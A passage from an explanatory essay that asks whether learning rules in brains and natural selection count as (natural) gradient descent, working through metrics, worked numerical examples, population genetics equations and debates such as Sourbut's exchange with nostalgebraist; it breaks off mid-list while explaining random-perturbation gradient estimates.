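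Shoji and colleagues also prove that every metric that does the job has this form.

For example, suppose the loss would fall fastest, by ordinary distance, if two weights rose equally, so y = (1, 1). The learning rule raises only the first weight, so g = (1, 0). Then y·g = 1, and every entry of yyᵀ is 1. The direction perpendicular to g is u = (0, 1), so uuᵀ has a 1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Adding yyᵀ and uuᵀ gives M = [[1, 1], [1, 2]], with the rows in inner brackets, and Mg = (1, 1) = y.

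Under this metric, the change (1, 0) has length 1 and lowers the loss at a rate of 1 per unit of length. The change (1, 1) lowers the loss twice as much, but its length is √5, or about 2.24, so its rate is 0.89. By ordinary distance, (1, 1) is steeper, with a rate of 1.41 against 1 for (1, 0). The metric makes g the steepest direction by assigning greater length to changes in the second weight.

So far the steps have been infinitely small. Real steps have a finite size, so extra conditions apply. If the loss is smooth and convex (shaped like a bowl, with no bumps or ridges), any step that lowers it still counts as gradient descent. If it isn't convex, Shoji and colleagues require the step to stay below a limit. That limit is lower when the loss surface bends downward more sharply and when g points further from the downhill direction.

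They give a case that violates the limit. The loss is −θ + 2 sin θ, and a rule jumps from θ = 0 to θ = 2π. This lowers the loss by 2π, about 6.28, even though the loss initially rises in the direction of the jump. With only one variable, a metric is a positive number, which can't change the sign of the gradient, so no metric makes this jump a gradient descent step.

Shoji and colleagues also cover rules that sometimes increase the loss, as long as the loss is lower at the end of some fixed period than at its start. They replace the loss at each moment with its average over the coming period, which falls steadily. This makes the theorem much broader. But the average depends on where the rule is about to take the weights, so one can no longer specify the objective without first looking at the changes, a drawback they don't discuss.

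In one test, they used feedback alignment, a rule that sends errors backward through fixed random connections, to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The network's loss jumped up and down, so they averaged it over 300 steps before computing the metric.

From all this they conclude that their results formally support the idea that "the gradient is a fundamental object underlying all learning processes". They had first circulated the work in 2024 under a title that was still a question, *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*

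### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is correct, and it is short because it assumes little. Any rule that improves performance counts as natural gradient descent, however poorly it does so. In the two-weight network, y is (24, 4), so a rule that raised only w₂ would not use the much larger slope for w₁. It would still be natural gradient descent, because y·g is positive.

Hebb's rule counts as natural gradient descent only some of the time. In that example, it raises w₁ by 0.02 and w₂ by 0.03 whatever the right answer is. If the right answer is 5, y·g is 24 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.6, so the change is a step of natural gradient descent. If the right answer is 1, y·g is −0.6, and no metric makes the same change natural gradient descent.

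The update leaves the objective undetermined, just as it does the metric. The update g = (1, 0) is steepest descent on the loss with y = (1, 1), and also on another loss with y = (1, −1), under the metric [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. The two losses differ in whether the second weight should go up or down, but someone who watched only the update couldn't tell which of them the system was lowering. A loss with y = (−1, 5) is excluded because y·g = −1, so any metric that turned g into this y would give g a squared length of −1.

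This leaves a choice for anyone who claims that learning is gradient descent. If they may pick the metric after seeing the updates, the claim amounts to little more than "learning improves something", which few people doubted. If they fix the metric beforehand, the claim says much more, and it can be false. (The dispute over whether natural selection is a form of SGD partly turns on the same choice.)

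In *Curl Descent*, Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025) study one way that learning in the brain could fail to be gradient descent. In the brain, the same local signals can strengthen one synapse and weaken another, and no known mechanism coordinates these differences. They model this by reversing the sign of ordinary gradient descent for the synapses of some neurons. They prove that if a network has both normal and reversed neurons, the resulting updates do not follow the ordinary gradient of any loss.

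Suppose w₁ in the small network follows the gradient while w₂ moves the wrong way, in very small steps. The network is right when w₁ times w₂ equals 2.5, and under this rule w₁² + w₂² never changes, so the weights can only move along a circle. What happens depends on where they start:

- From (0.5, 3), the loss falls steadily to zero and the weights settle near (0.86, 2.92).
- From (3, 0.5), the loss climbs from 4 to about 203 before it falls to zero, with the weights near (−0.86, −2.92).
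- From (0.5, 0.5), the weights go round the circle forever and the network never learns.

This rule isn't gradient descent in any of the three runs if we measure distance in the ordinary way. If we can choose the metric after the run, the run from (0.5, 3) counts as natural gradient descent, because its loss always falls. If we can also average over a long enough period, the run from (3, 0.5) counts too, even though its loss rises fifty-fold along the way. The run that circles endlessly still doesn't count, because its weights keep returning to earlier values, so no quantity that depends only on the weights can fall all the way around the circle.

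Reversed neurons did less damage in large networks than one might expect. According to Ninou and colleagues' calculations for linear networks, up to half the neurons feeding the output can have the reversed rule before the correct solutions become unstable. Reversing neurons in the earlier layer is safe only if the hidden layer is at least about three times the size of the input. Otherwise, learning can become chaotic. Some nonlinear networks learned faster with the mixed rule than with gradient descent, because a temporary increase in error moved the weights out of regions where the gradient is almost zero. These theoretical and simulated results show that a network can learn well without following the ordinary gradient of any function, but they don't show that brains learn this way.

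### The reply that physiologists were always looking for gradients

Blake Richards and Konrad Kording would not accept that the free-metric version is empty. In *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients* (2023), they argue roughly that if a system improves through small changes, those changes have to correlate with the downhill gradient of whatever measures its performance. Physiologists who study how changes in synapses can improve behaviour have therefore been looking for mechanisms that approximate a gradient, even if they didn't use the word.

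Familiar findings fit this description. Hebb's rule changes a synapse only if the neuron before it was active, so it leaves alone a synapse that couldn't have contributed. Likewise, in the small network, an input of zero makes the slope for w₁ zero. Where dopamine controls plasticity, the changes depend on reward and stop when everything happens as expected, because there is nothing to correct.

The argument is sound, but "correlates with the gradient" is a weak condition. It is the same condition as y·g > 0, and a rule that raises only w₂ meets it. The reply is nontrivial because correlation comes in degrees, so we can measure how closely an update follows the gradient.

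The obvious measure is the angle ψ between g and y. It is 0 degrees for ordinary gradient descent and 90 degrees for a change that neither helps nor hurts. Shoji and colleagues connect it to their theorem by asking how distorted the metric has to be. Every metric stretches some directions more than others, and its condition number κ is the ratio of the greatest stretch to the least, in terms of squared length. For the least distorted metric that makes g the steepest direction,

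κ = (1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

When ψ is 0 degrees, κ is 1, so ordinary distance is enough. In the worked example, g is at 45 degrees to y, and κ is about 5.8, which the metric [[1, 1], [1, 3]] achieves. The metric found in that example, [[1, 1], [1, 2]], has a κ of 6.9. The rule that raises only w₂ is at about 80.5 degrees to y and needs a metric with a κ of about 146. As ψ approaches 90 degrees, κ grows without limit.

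κ is far more informative in a large network. If we change a billion weights at random and keep the change only if it helps, the cosine of the angle will typically be around 0.00003, which puts κ at about 4 billion. If someone measured a κ of 6 in a brain with that many synapses, luck would not be a plausible explanation. Something would have to be giving the synapses information about the gradient. In this form the claim is a matter of degree and an experiment could count against it, which is an improvement on the theorem alone.

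This measure still depends on the choice of units. When the engineer recorded w₁ in tenths, y changed from (24, 4) to (2.4, 4). An update that exactly follows the gradient in the old units is proportional to (240, 4) in the new ones. The angle between them is about 58 degrees and κ is about 12, although the network and the update are the same. Only y·g keeps its value, and by itself it shows only that the update helps. So before reporting an angle, an experimenter has to choose which quantities to measure and in what units, and has to know what the brain is trying to improve.

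### Choosing the metric on other grounds

Surace and colleagues suggest taking the metric from some fact about biology and then checking whether the brain's changes are steepest descent under it. The metric could be based on energy, for example. A synapse releases its transmitter only some of the time, and raising the probability of release from 0.9 to 1.0 may take more energy than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, so the metric could treat the first change as larger. Alternatively, the metric could treat equal percentage changes as equally large. If many neurons are of the same type and do the same job, the metric should probably treat them alike. A principle that only narrows the choice of metric is still useful, because data can then be used to choose among those that remain. At present the data help little, because the measurements of release probability that Surace and colleagues discuss are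 compatible with ordinary distance but probably can't rule out a metric based on energy.

#### Distance between outputs

Kreutzer, Senn and Petrovici, in *Natural-gradient learning for spiking neurons*, base their metric on what a neuron does. They start from a problem like the one with the bell curve. Synapses sit at different places on a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its input, and the voltage from a distant synapse fades on its way to the cell body. Suppose it fades by half, and gradient descent on the synapse's strength measured at the cell body gives an increase of 0.1. If the strength is measured at the dendrite instead, the slope is half as steep, so gradient descent gives an increase of 0.05, which reaches the cell body as 0.025. The predicted change at the cell body therefore differs by a factor of four depending on where the synapse's strength is measured.

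Kreutzer and colleagues solve this by measuring the distance between two settings of the synapses by how much the neuron's firing changes. They use the Fisher metric, which measures the distance between probability distributions. Some writers reserve the name "natural gradient" for gradient descent with this metric. The result no longer depends on where along the dendrite one measures. In simulations, a neuron with a hundred inputs learned to imitate another neuron's spikes faster with this rule than with ordinary gradient descent, even after the researchers had tuned the step size separately for each.

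The metric has consequences that experiments can test. Distant synapses should change more than near ones, by just enough to make up for the fading. Synapses that received no input should change too, usually in the opposite direction from the active ones. Ordinary gradient descent on the synapses can't change a synapse that received no input, because each synapse's update is proportional to its input. Experimenters had seen such changes in the hippocampus, the amygdala and the visual cortex before the theory existed, so the theory explains their results but didn't predict them.

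The evidence on distance is less clear. One experiment found that plasticity weakens farther from the cell body. Kreutzer and colleagues reply that the experiment compared synapses whose effects on the neuron differed from the start, whereas their prediction concerns synapses that are otherwise equivalent. They may be right, but this condition makes the prediction harder to refute.

They also make two predictions that nobody had tested when they wrote. The first is that more variable input should strengthen synapses less in standard experiments. The second is that neurons whose firing responds less steeply to voltage should learn faster. The second is especially useful for comparing the two metrics, because ordinary gradient descent predicts that these neurons learn more slowly.

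The theory covers single neurons that already receive a signal that indicates when they should have fired. Kreutzer and colleagues don't think the brain could apply the exact natural gradient to a whole network, because the change at one neuron would depend on the state of other neurons. They propose calculating the gradient separately for each neuron as an approximation.

Surace and colleagues also have a reservation about the Fisher metric itself. It has a special status in statistics, but it isn't clear why natural selection would have favoured it.

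#### Distance between weights

The other line of work starts from the strengths of synapses. Ordinary gradient descent adds to or subtracts from a weight and can change its sign, which would turn an excitatory synapse (one that makes the next neuron more likely to fire) into an inhibitory one. In the brain, a neuron's outgoing synapses stay either excitatory or inhibitory, which neuroscientists call Dale's law. Synaptic strengths also tend to be log-normal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, so there are many weak synapses and a few very strong ones.

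*Brain-like learning with exponentiated gradients* (Cornford et al., 2025) proposes a rule that fits both facts. *What Do Synaptic Weight Distributions Tell Us About Learning in the Brain?*, an article from the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes the steps for positive weights: take the logarithm of each weight, subtract the step size times the slope, and convert the result back into a weight. In effect, this multiplies the weight by a factor. If two weights of 0.1 and 1 both have a slope of 1 and the step size is 0.2, gradient descent changes them to −0.1 and 0.8, so the smaller weight changes sign. The exponentiated rule multiplies both by about 0.82, which gives 0.082 and 0.82.

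For small steps, this rule is steepest descent under a metric that divides each squared change by the weight, so a given change counts ten times as much at a synapse of weight 0.1 as at one of weight 1. Cornford and colleagues report that networks trained this way end up with log-normal weights and do better than networks trained by gradient descent when only a few inputs matter or when synapses are pruned. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* uses the same rule in a detailed computer model of cortex because the rule treats synapses realistically.

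Pogodin and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity*, turned this into a proposed measurement. They show that, for a range of losses and under mild assumptions about the data, the distribution of weights after learning depends on the metric and not on the loss or the data. The log-normal distributions that experimenters have found in several brain areas therefore don't fit ordinary distance. To find the metric that does, an experimenter could measure the same synapses before and after learning and look for the scale on which the changes form a bell curve. A logarithmic scale would support the exponentiated rule. This method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what the brain is trying to improve.

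Measuring the distribution of synaptic weights could tell rival metrics apart, but it couldn't establish that the brain follows a gradient. *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity* acknowledges that its analysis assumes the brain seeks the greatest improvement for the least synaptic change, which is steepest descent under some metric. Synapses that grew and shrank by random percentages, without learning anything, would also drift toward a log-normal distribution.

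Both proposals are natural gradient descent, but they predict different changes at some synapses. A synapse that received no input changes under the rule that Kreutzer and colleagues derived, but not under the exponentiated rule. The exponentiated rule multiplies that synapse's strength by 1 because its slope is zero. An experimenter can therefore test one metric against the other by stimulating one set of synapses and recording from neighbouring synapses that receive no input. This test is possible only once each proposal specifies its metric.

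## Natural selection as gradient ascent

The obvious quantity for natural selection to climb is the population's mean fitness. In some population genetics formulas, the change selection causes in a population equals the slope of mean fitness times a measure of the population's variation. These formulas are exact only under certain assumptions.

### Selection between types

Suppose a dish contains two types of bacteria. The first leaves 1.2 descendants per generation on average and the second leaves 1.0. If p is the first type's share of the population, mean fitness is 1 + 0.2p. Its slope is 0.2 at every value of p, so ordinary gradient ascent would raise p by the same amount each generation.

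Selection raises the first type's share, p, by an amount that depends on p. After one generation the share is 1.2p/(1 + 0.2p). A share of 0.2 rises by 0.031 to 0.231, and a share of 0.5 rises by 0.045 to 0.545. A share of 0.99 rises by less than 0.002, because hardly any bacteria of the second type are left to replace.

In each case the gain equals p(1 − p) times the slope, 0.2/(1 + 0.2p), of the logarithm of mean fitness. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the population if we count each bacterium of the first type as 1 and every other bacterium as 0.

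The mathematician Siavash Shahshahani turned this factor into a metric in 1979. To get the squared length of a change, one divides the square of each type's change in share by its current share and adds up the results. A rise of one percentage point in p has a length of 0.02 if p starts at 0.5, but 0.1 if p starts at 0.01.

Two types are a weak test of direction, since p can only go up or down. Suppose three types have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 and make up 10, 60 and 30 percent of the population. By ordinary distance, the steepest way to raise mean fitness is to shrink the third type, enlarge the first by the same amount and leave the second alone. Selection enlarges the first and second types equally, by about 1.1 percentage points each, because the second, though less fit, has six times as many members. Per unit of Shahshahani's length, mean fitness rises by 0.060 in selection's direction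 and 0.055 in the other. Per unit of ordinary distance, it rises by 0.122 in selection's direction and 0.141 in the other.

The general rule is the replicator equation, in which each type's share changes in proportion to the share times the difference between the type's fitness and the mean. If the fitnesses are constant, this is steepest ascent of mean fitness under Shahshahani's metric. The metric depends only on the current shares, not on the fitnesses, so it doesn't have to be chosen after seeing the result. Selection therefore meets the requirement about direction when fitnesses are constant.

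The metric differs from the one in ordinary SGD but matches that of the exponentiated rule that Cornford and colleagues proposed for synapses. Both rules update by multiplication, so a share of exactly zero stays at zero however steep the slope is. New types have to come from mutation, which this form of the replicator equation leaves out.

### Selection on continuous traits

Many traits, such as the size of a bird's beak, vary continuously and depend on many genes. The biologist Russell Lande published the standard equation for them in 1979:

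Δz̄ = G ∇ ln w̄

Here z̄ is the list of mean trait values, and ∇ ln w̄ is the gradient of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to those means. The matrix G contains the heritable variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair of traits, which is positive if the same genes tend to raise both. The formula for two types of bacteria has the same form, with p(1 − p) in place of G.

Suppose selection favors longer, shallower beaks, with slopes of 0.1 for length and −0.05 for depth. Each trait has a heritable variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.4. Mean length then changes by 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.03, and mean depth by 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.015. Beaks get deeper even though shallower ones would be better, because the genes that lengthen beaks also deepen them. Mean fitness still rises, and the combined change is steepest ascent under a metric that assigns a greater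 distance to changing one trait alone than to changing both in the same direction.

Read literally, Buckman's claim that the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness is wrong for beak depth. The combined change in all the traits increases fitness, but a single trait can change in the direction that would lower fitness with the other traits held fixed. Selection would make the same update as ordinary gradient ascent only if every trait had the same heritable variance and no two traits were correlated.

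Lande's equation assumes that the traits and their heritable parts follow bell curves, and that an individual's fitness depends on its own traits and not on how common they are. Predicting change over many generations also requires assuming that G stays roughly constant, although selection uses up some of the variation that G measures.

### The Price equation and Frank's law

An evolutionary biologist has recently proposed one law for selection and machine learning together. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970. It gives the change from one generation to the next in a population's average value of any quantity θ:

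Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here w is fitness relative to the population mean. The first term, a covariance, is the change that happens because individuals with some values of θ leave more descendants than others. The second is the average change in θ between parents and their descendants, weighted by the number of descendants.

Frank rewrites the covariance as the variance of θ times the slope of a straight line fitted to a plot of fitness against θ. With several traits, the variance becomes a covariance matrix M and the slope becomes a list f. He calls the second term the bias b, adds a noise term ξ, and gets

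Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

He then finds the same parts in many learning algorithms:

| Process | Metric M | Force f | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance of traits in the population | Slope of fitness on the traits | Differences between parents and offspring |
| Gradient descent | One fixed scale for all weights | Slopes of the loss, with signs reversed | None |
| Newton's method, an older technique that uses curvature | Inverse of the loss's curvature | Slopes of the loss, with signs reversed | None |
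| Adam, a common refinement of SGD | A separate scale for each weight, based on past slopes | Slopes on a sample of the data | Momentum |

This is a useful way to see how the algorithms differ, but Frank says the law is "not an empirical hypothesis". In the Price equation, a type's relative fitness is its share after a change divided by its share before, so the equation is true of any change.

Suppose a flood kills mostly bacteria of the second type, and the first type's share rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The relative fitnesses calculated from this change are 1.4 and 0.6. The formula then contains a strong force in favour of the first type, even if it was pure luck which bacteria died. Putting the change into the noise term instead would require an independent estimate of how fit the two types were.

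Frank separates this descriptive use of the equation from a deductive use, which starts with a known performance function and calculates the new shares. Only the deductive use specifies the objective in advance, and the claim that selection follows a gradient can be false only in that use.

The move from populations to single networks is also less direct than the shared formula suggests. As a population becomes uniform, its covariance matrix shrinks to zero and selection stops. A network with one set of weights has no such variation, yet it keeps learning. Frank therefore replaces the covariance with other measures of geometry for single networks. He argues that this is legitimate because the change depends only on the values of M, f and b (and the noise), wherever they come from. That argument is enough for a shared form, but it doesn't address the requirement about route, which concerns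 where the values come from.

### Sourbut's proof

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, set out to prove that mutation and selection perform a kind of SGD. In his first model, a genome is a list of numbers, and a function f gives each genome a score. A parent splits into an exact copy and a mutant, one of which becomes the next parent. The mutant's chance of becoming the next parent depends on how much its score exceeds the parent's. A step is complete when a mutant succeeds, however many tries that takes.

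The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. The chance that a particular mutation is the next step is proportional to the chance that it arises times the chance that it wins.
2. For a very small mutation, the difference in score is the length of the mutation times the slope of f in that direction.
3. Mutations to either side of the gradient are equally common and equally likely to win, so their sideways parts cancel on average.
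4. A mutation along the gradient is as common as the opposite one, but it wins more often. The average step therefore points along the gradient.

For example, suppose the possible mutations are one unit uphill, downhill, left or right, and that they win 60, 40, 50 and 50 percent of the time, respectively. The next step is then uphill 30 percent of the time, downhill 20 percent, left 25 percent and right 25 percent. The average step is 0.1 units uphill, with no sideways movement.

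Sourbut lists six assumptions and says that none is wholly true of real evolution:

1. *The fitness function is fixed.* In nature it changes with the environment and with the other organisms in it.
2. *The genome is continuous.* DNA consists of discrete letters, so it has no slopes in the strict sense, only differences between one sequence and another.
3. *Mutations are equally likely in every direction.* If some directions are more common, the average step tilts toward them, and Sourbut calls the result biased SGD.
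4. *Mutations are infinitely small.* With larger ones, the population compares fitness at two separate points, which gives only an approximation to the slope.
5. *The population has one or two members.* The same proof covers a larger population if each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises.
6. *Genomes never mix.* There is no sex, and no transfer of genes between individuals as in bacteria.

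The third assumption can be partly relaxed. If mutations vary more in some directions than others but still average out to zero, the average step is their covariance matrix times the gradient, as in Lande's equation. This is still steepest ascent, but the pattern of mutation determines the metric. If mutations tend to push a trait one way regardless of fitness, the average step is not steepest ascent under any metric, because the population would move even where the gradient is zero.

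Sourbut's second model drops the last two assumptions. It has a large population whose members exchange genes, so many mutations can spread at the same time. He divides the genome into the part that everyone shares and the mutations still spreading or dying out. Because the population mixes, each mutation eventually reaches everyone or disappears, and its chance of reaching everyone grows with its effect on the score. So each mutation that reaches everyone points along the gradient on average, and so does the sum of these mutations. Sourbut only sketches the proof, which assumes that the whole population keeps mixing and that the mutations are so small that none affects the value of another.

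### The exchange with nostalgebraist

The pseudonymous machine learning writer nostalgebraist accepted that there was some relationship but objected to calling it an equivalence. One objection concerns noise, which in SGD comes from sampling the data. Suppose one training example would raise two weights by 1 and 2 units, and another would lower them by the same amounts. The average gradient is zero, but SGD on one example at a time always raises or lowers both weights together. In Sourbut's model the two weights would wander independently, because f is flat in both directions and mutations don't favour one combination over another.

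Another objection is about step size. Sourbut proved only that the average step doesn't get shorter as the slope gets steeper. In ordinary gradient descent, each step is the slope multiplied by a constant, and nostalgebraist asked when, if ever, this is also true of selection.

The model also seemed biologically doubtful. Selection in biology means leaving more or fewer descendants than average, while in the first model a parent keeps producing candidates until one replaces it. And f is only a score that helps determine which individual wins, not fitness in the biological sense.

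The broadest objection was that the result was inevitable. If mutations are equally likely in every direction and too small for curvature to matter, the gradient is the only thing in the model with a direction, so the average step has to depend on it. By this standard, nostalgebraist argued, almost any optimizer that doesn't calculate curvature would count as gradient descent. But engineers keep inventing new optimizers because the differences between them matter. Adam trains networks much faster than SGD and finds different kinds of solutions.

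Sourbut replied that sampling noise would appear if one added a range of environments in which organisms compete. His second model already had a population, and a more realistic one could produce correlated changes, as real genetics does. He used "fitness" in Darwin's older sense of being suited to one's surroundings. He considered the step size a minor detail, since many practical versions of SGD change it. He conceded that he hadn't shown that the noise was the same, and later wrote that "SGD" without qualification might mislead. He would now place his models in a broader class of stochastic gradient methods.

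That concession settles much of the dispute. Nostalgebraist is right about the strict claim, because a proof about the average step doesn't show that the noise, step size or procedure is the same. But the proof does show that the average step points along the gradient, which is a stronger result than improvement by small steps. The result is unsurprising, since it follows easily from symmetry, but it is still true.

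### Training a network by mutation

Physicists had already answered the question about step size for a very similar procedure. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a network that learns without backpropagation. The computer adds a small random number to every weight and calculates the new loss. It then keeps or rejects the whole mutation, according to one of two rules:

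- If it always keeps improvements and sometimes keeps harmful mutations, with a probability that falls as the harm grows, the average change is a constant times the gradient. The constant is βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β measures how strictly the rule rejects harm.
- If it never keeps a harmful mutation, the average change still points down the gradient, but its length is σ/√(2π) however steep or gentle the slope is.

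So selection can have a constant learning rate if it is tolerant enough. This is also true in Sourbut's model if the mutant's chance of winning changes smoothly with its advantage. Selection that always picks the better of two genomes doesn't have a constant learning rate.

The two-weight network from the first section has slopes of −24 and −4. Under the strict rule, with mutations of typical size 0.001, the average change per trial is about 0.00039 for w₁ and 0.00007 for w₂, the same six-to-one ratio as in gradient descent. But the typical change in each weight in a single trial, counting rejections as zero, is about 0.0007, so any single step is mostly noise even though the direction is correct on average.

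Whitelam and colleagues checked the mathematics on real networks. They used mutation and selection to train a network with 90 adjustable weights to reproduce a sine wave, then averaged the weights over a thousand independent runs. The averages stayed close to the weights from gradient descent, with some discrepancy in the largest ones. The results were similar for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, averaged over a hundred runs. The two methods no longer matched when the mutations were too large, although some networks can still learn with mutations of that size.

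In a test with the more tolerant rule, single runs looked little like gradient descent, and only their average matched it. This matters for comparisons with evolution because life on Earth has had only one run. Large populations reduce the noise, but Whitelam and colleagues' proof covers one network at a time and doesn't automatically extend to populations. They say that more complicated schemes, such as populations of networks that communicate, don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

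*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) also connects the two methods through a limit in which they become equivalent. It points out that the noise from SGD's random samples helps it generalize instead of getting stuck in poor solutions. If so, the difference in noise that nostalgebraist pointed to could affect what kind of solution each process finds.

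### Rock, paper, scissors

All these results except Frank's general law assume that fitness doesn't depend on what the rest of the population is doing, but it often does. For example, male side-blotched lizards come in three types with different ways of getting mates, and each type tends to do well against one of the others and badly against the third.

Suppose three types compete like the moves in rock-paper-scissors. Each has a fitness of 1, plus 0.2 times the share of the type it beats, minus 0.2 times the share of the type that beats it. With 50 percent rock, 30 percent paper and 20 percent scissors, the fitnesses are 0.98, 1.06 and 0.96, and the mean is 1. In the next generation the shares change to 49, 31.8 and 19.2 percent, but the mean is still 1. It is 1 whatever the shares are, because the gains and losses between types cancel in the mean.

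Mean fitness is therefore the same for every mix of the three strategies, yet selection keeps changing the mix. Paper spreads, then scissors, then rock. In the limit of very small steps, the product of the three shares never changes, so the population follows a closed loop back to where it started. No choice of metric can make this an ascent, for the same reason as with the partly reversed learning rule that circled forever.

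The Price equation still holds, and it gives one reason why people might think selection is climbing here. If the fitnesses stayed at 0.98, 1.06 and 0.96, the change in shares would raise the mean by 0.0016. But as paper becomes more common and rock and scissors become rarer, the fitnesses change by just enough to lower the mean by 0.0016. The changes in fitness that selection causes always cancel the increase it would otherwise produce, so the mean stays the same.

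Selection can also lower a population's mean fitness. Suppose each cooperator gives up 0.1 of its fitness to produce a benefit of 0.3 that the whole population shares, and defectors share the benefit without contributing. If c is the fraction of cooperators, their fitness is 0.9 + 0.3c, the defectors' is 1 + 0.3c, and the mean is 1 + 0.2c. Defectors are always fitter by 0.1, so selection drives c toward zero and mean fitness from as much as 1.2 down to 1. Selection does increase the fraction of defectors, but we would have to know already that defectors win to choose that fraction as the objective.

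A similar conflict exists inside genomes. Normally, a gene variant that an animal inherited from only one parent ends up in half of its sperm or eggs. In mice, a cluster of genes called the t haplotype ends up in more than half of the sperm that fertilize eggs, because it damages the sperm that lack it. It can spread even though it makes its carriers less fit, so selection doesn't increase the organism's fitness in this case.

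Sourbut acknowledges that his fixed fitness function leaves all this out. He suggests that real selection resembles SGD only locally, and that over longer periods it is more like self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. The comparison is reasonable, since a game-playing program's opponents improve as it does. But if he is right, selection is gradient ascent on one objective only while the fitness function stays close to constant.

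### Chance, weather and new species

In a small population, luck can outweigh selection. Suppose each new generation of the two types of bacteria consists of only ten cells, drawn at random from the offspring of the last. If the fitter type starts with a share of 0.5, its expected share in the next generation is still 0.545, but there is about a 27 percent chance that its share will fall. Biologists call these random changes genetic drift.

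Drift alone doesn't violate the requirement about direction, which allows for noise like that of SGD. But chance can eliminate a type, and then selection can't make it more common. Drift also lets harmful mutations spread. According to a standard formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, a mutation that lowers its carrier's fitness by 0.01 percent per copy spreads through a population of 1,000 animals about 80 percent as often as a mutation with no effect. In a population of a million, it almost never does. How closely evolution follows a slope therefore depends on population size.

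A changing environment weakens the claim less, and one kind of change strengthens the resemblance to SGD. Suppose the first type of bacteria has a fitness of 1.2 in wet years and 0.8 in dry years, the second type always has a fitness of 1.0, and wet and dry years alternate. Both types have an average fitness of 1.0, but the first type still declines. Starting from a share of 0.5, it rises to 0.545 after a wet year, falls to 0.490 after the following dry year, and is down to about 0.115 after a hundred years.

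The average of mean fitness over the years has no slope here, so it can't explain the decline, but the average of the logarithm of mean fitness slopes in the direction of the decline. Each year selection follows the slope for that year's weather, as SGD follows the slope for one sample of data. Sourbut meant this kind of sampling in his reply about noise, and it can produce the correlations his original model lacked. If wet years favour both deep roots and broad leaves, and dry years favour neither, the two traits will rise and fall together.

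If the environment keeps changing in one direction, as when predators get faster, mean fitness may never increase, even though selection responds correctly every generation. The requirement about response to change is only that the updates follow the new objective, and they do as long as the population still has the necessary variation.

Speciation is harder to describe as gradient ascent. Suppose an island has large seeds and small seeds, and birds with medium beaks are bad at eating both. If the population's mean beak size is exactly in between, the slope of mean fitness is zero, and Lande's equation predicts that the mean won't change. Gradient ascent with a little noise would eventually move to one side. But if birds come to mate mostly with others like themselves, the population can split into a small-beaked group and a large-beaked group, with no birds at the overall mean.

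In nostalgebraist's view, this would be common in the high-dimensional landscapes of neural networks. A spread-out population would soon split into separate groups and look like many runs of gradient descent instead of one. Sourbut's second model prevents this by assuming that the whole population keeps mixing. He considers speciation largely irrelevant to machine learning, where there is usually one network. That may be right for someone using evolution to think about AI, but a model of life without speciation leaves out how one lineage became millions of species.

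### Selection as multiplicative weight updates

In 2014 the computer scientist Erick Chastain and colleagues proposed that selection in sexual populations is a different algorithm, multiplicative weight updates, which is a method for choosing repeatedly among several options. The method gives each option a share. After every round it multiplies each share by 1 + ηℓ, where ℓ is the option's payoff and η is a step size, and then rescales the shares to add up to one. With η = 0.2 and payoffs of 1 and 0, the multipliers are 1.2 and 1.0, the same as the fitnesses of the two types of bacteria.

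Chastain and colleagues treat each gene as a player in a game. The gene's variants are its options, and each variant's frequency is the share assigned to that option. All the genes in an organism receive the same payoff, which depends on the organism's fitness. When selection is weak, so that all fitnesses are close to 1, the standard equations for sexual populations become the same as those for genes playing this game with multiplicative updates.

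The proposal is more compatible with gradient ascent than it seems. *Making the most of potential* gives a version without the step size, in which each share is multiplied directly by its payoff. This version is exactly the replicator equation, which is steepest ascent under Shahshahani's metric when payoffs are constant. Frank points out that Bayes' rule for revising beliefs also has this form. If a hypothesis has a probability of 0.2 and makes the new evidence 1.2 times as likely as its rival does, its probability rises to 0.231, just as the bacteria's share does. The same update can therefore be selection, a step of gradient ascent, a multiplicative update and an inference, and we can't tell from the name which comparison will be informative.

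*Game changing mutation* points out that, in the range of step sizes that Chastain and colleagues study, the multiplicative method is not a step-by-step approximation of the replicator equation. Chastain and colleagues also did not prove that fitness always rises or that the population settles down, only that if it does settle, sexual reproduction will achieve maximal fitness. *Game changing mutation* reports from its own analysis that mean fitness in a sexual population rises steadily, at the maximal rate, until it reaches a local maximum. Gradient ascent can also stop on a peak that isn't the highest.

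## What it costs to find the gradient

Sourbut's proof does not account for how many mutants fail before each step. Backpropagation finds the same direction without trial and error. The requirement about route concerns this difference, which affects how much work a process needs and what information it uses.

### Counting the work

Running a network once takes about one multiplication per weight. In the small network, these are w₁ times the input and w₂ times the hidden value. Backpropagation adds at most two multiplications per weight, one to find the weight's slope and one to pass the error back to the previous neuron. Finding every slope therefore takes about as much computation as running the network three times, whether it has two weights or a billion.

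Testing one weight at a time takes a separate run for each weight. One shortcut is to change all the weights at random at once and see whether the loss falls, but only an average over many trials can separate the weights' effects. Suppose a trial raises w₁ by 0.001 and lowers w₂ by 0.002, and the loss falls by about 0.016. That total doesn't show that lowering w₂ raised the loss by 0.008, because raising w₁ lowered it by about 0.024.

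The accuracy of that average depends on the number of weights, d, and the number of trials, n. In each trial, the computer draws a tiny random change for every weight from the same bell curve and multiplies the whole list of changes by the improvement it causes. The estimate of the gradient is the average of these products. Its accuracy follows in five steps:

1. Choose axes so that the first one points straight downhill, and choose units in which the slope and the typical size of a random change are both 1. The improvement from a random change ε is then just its first entry, ε₁.
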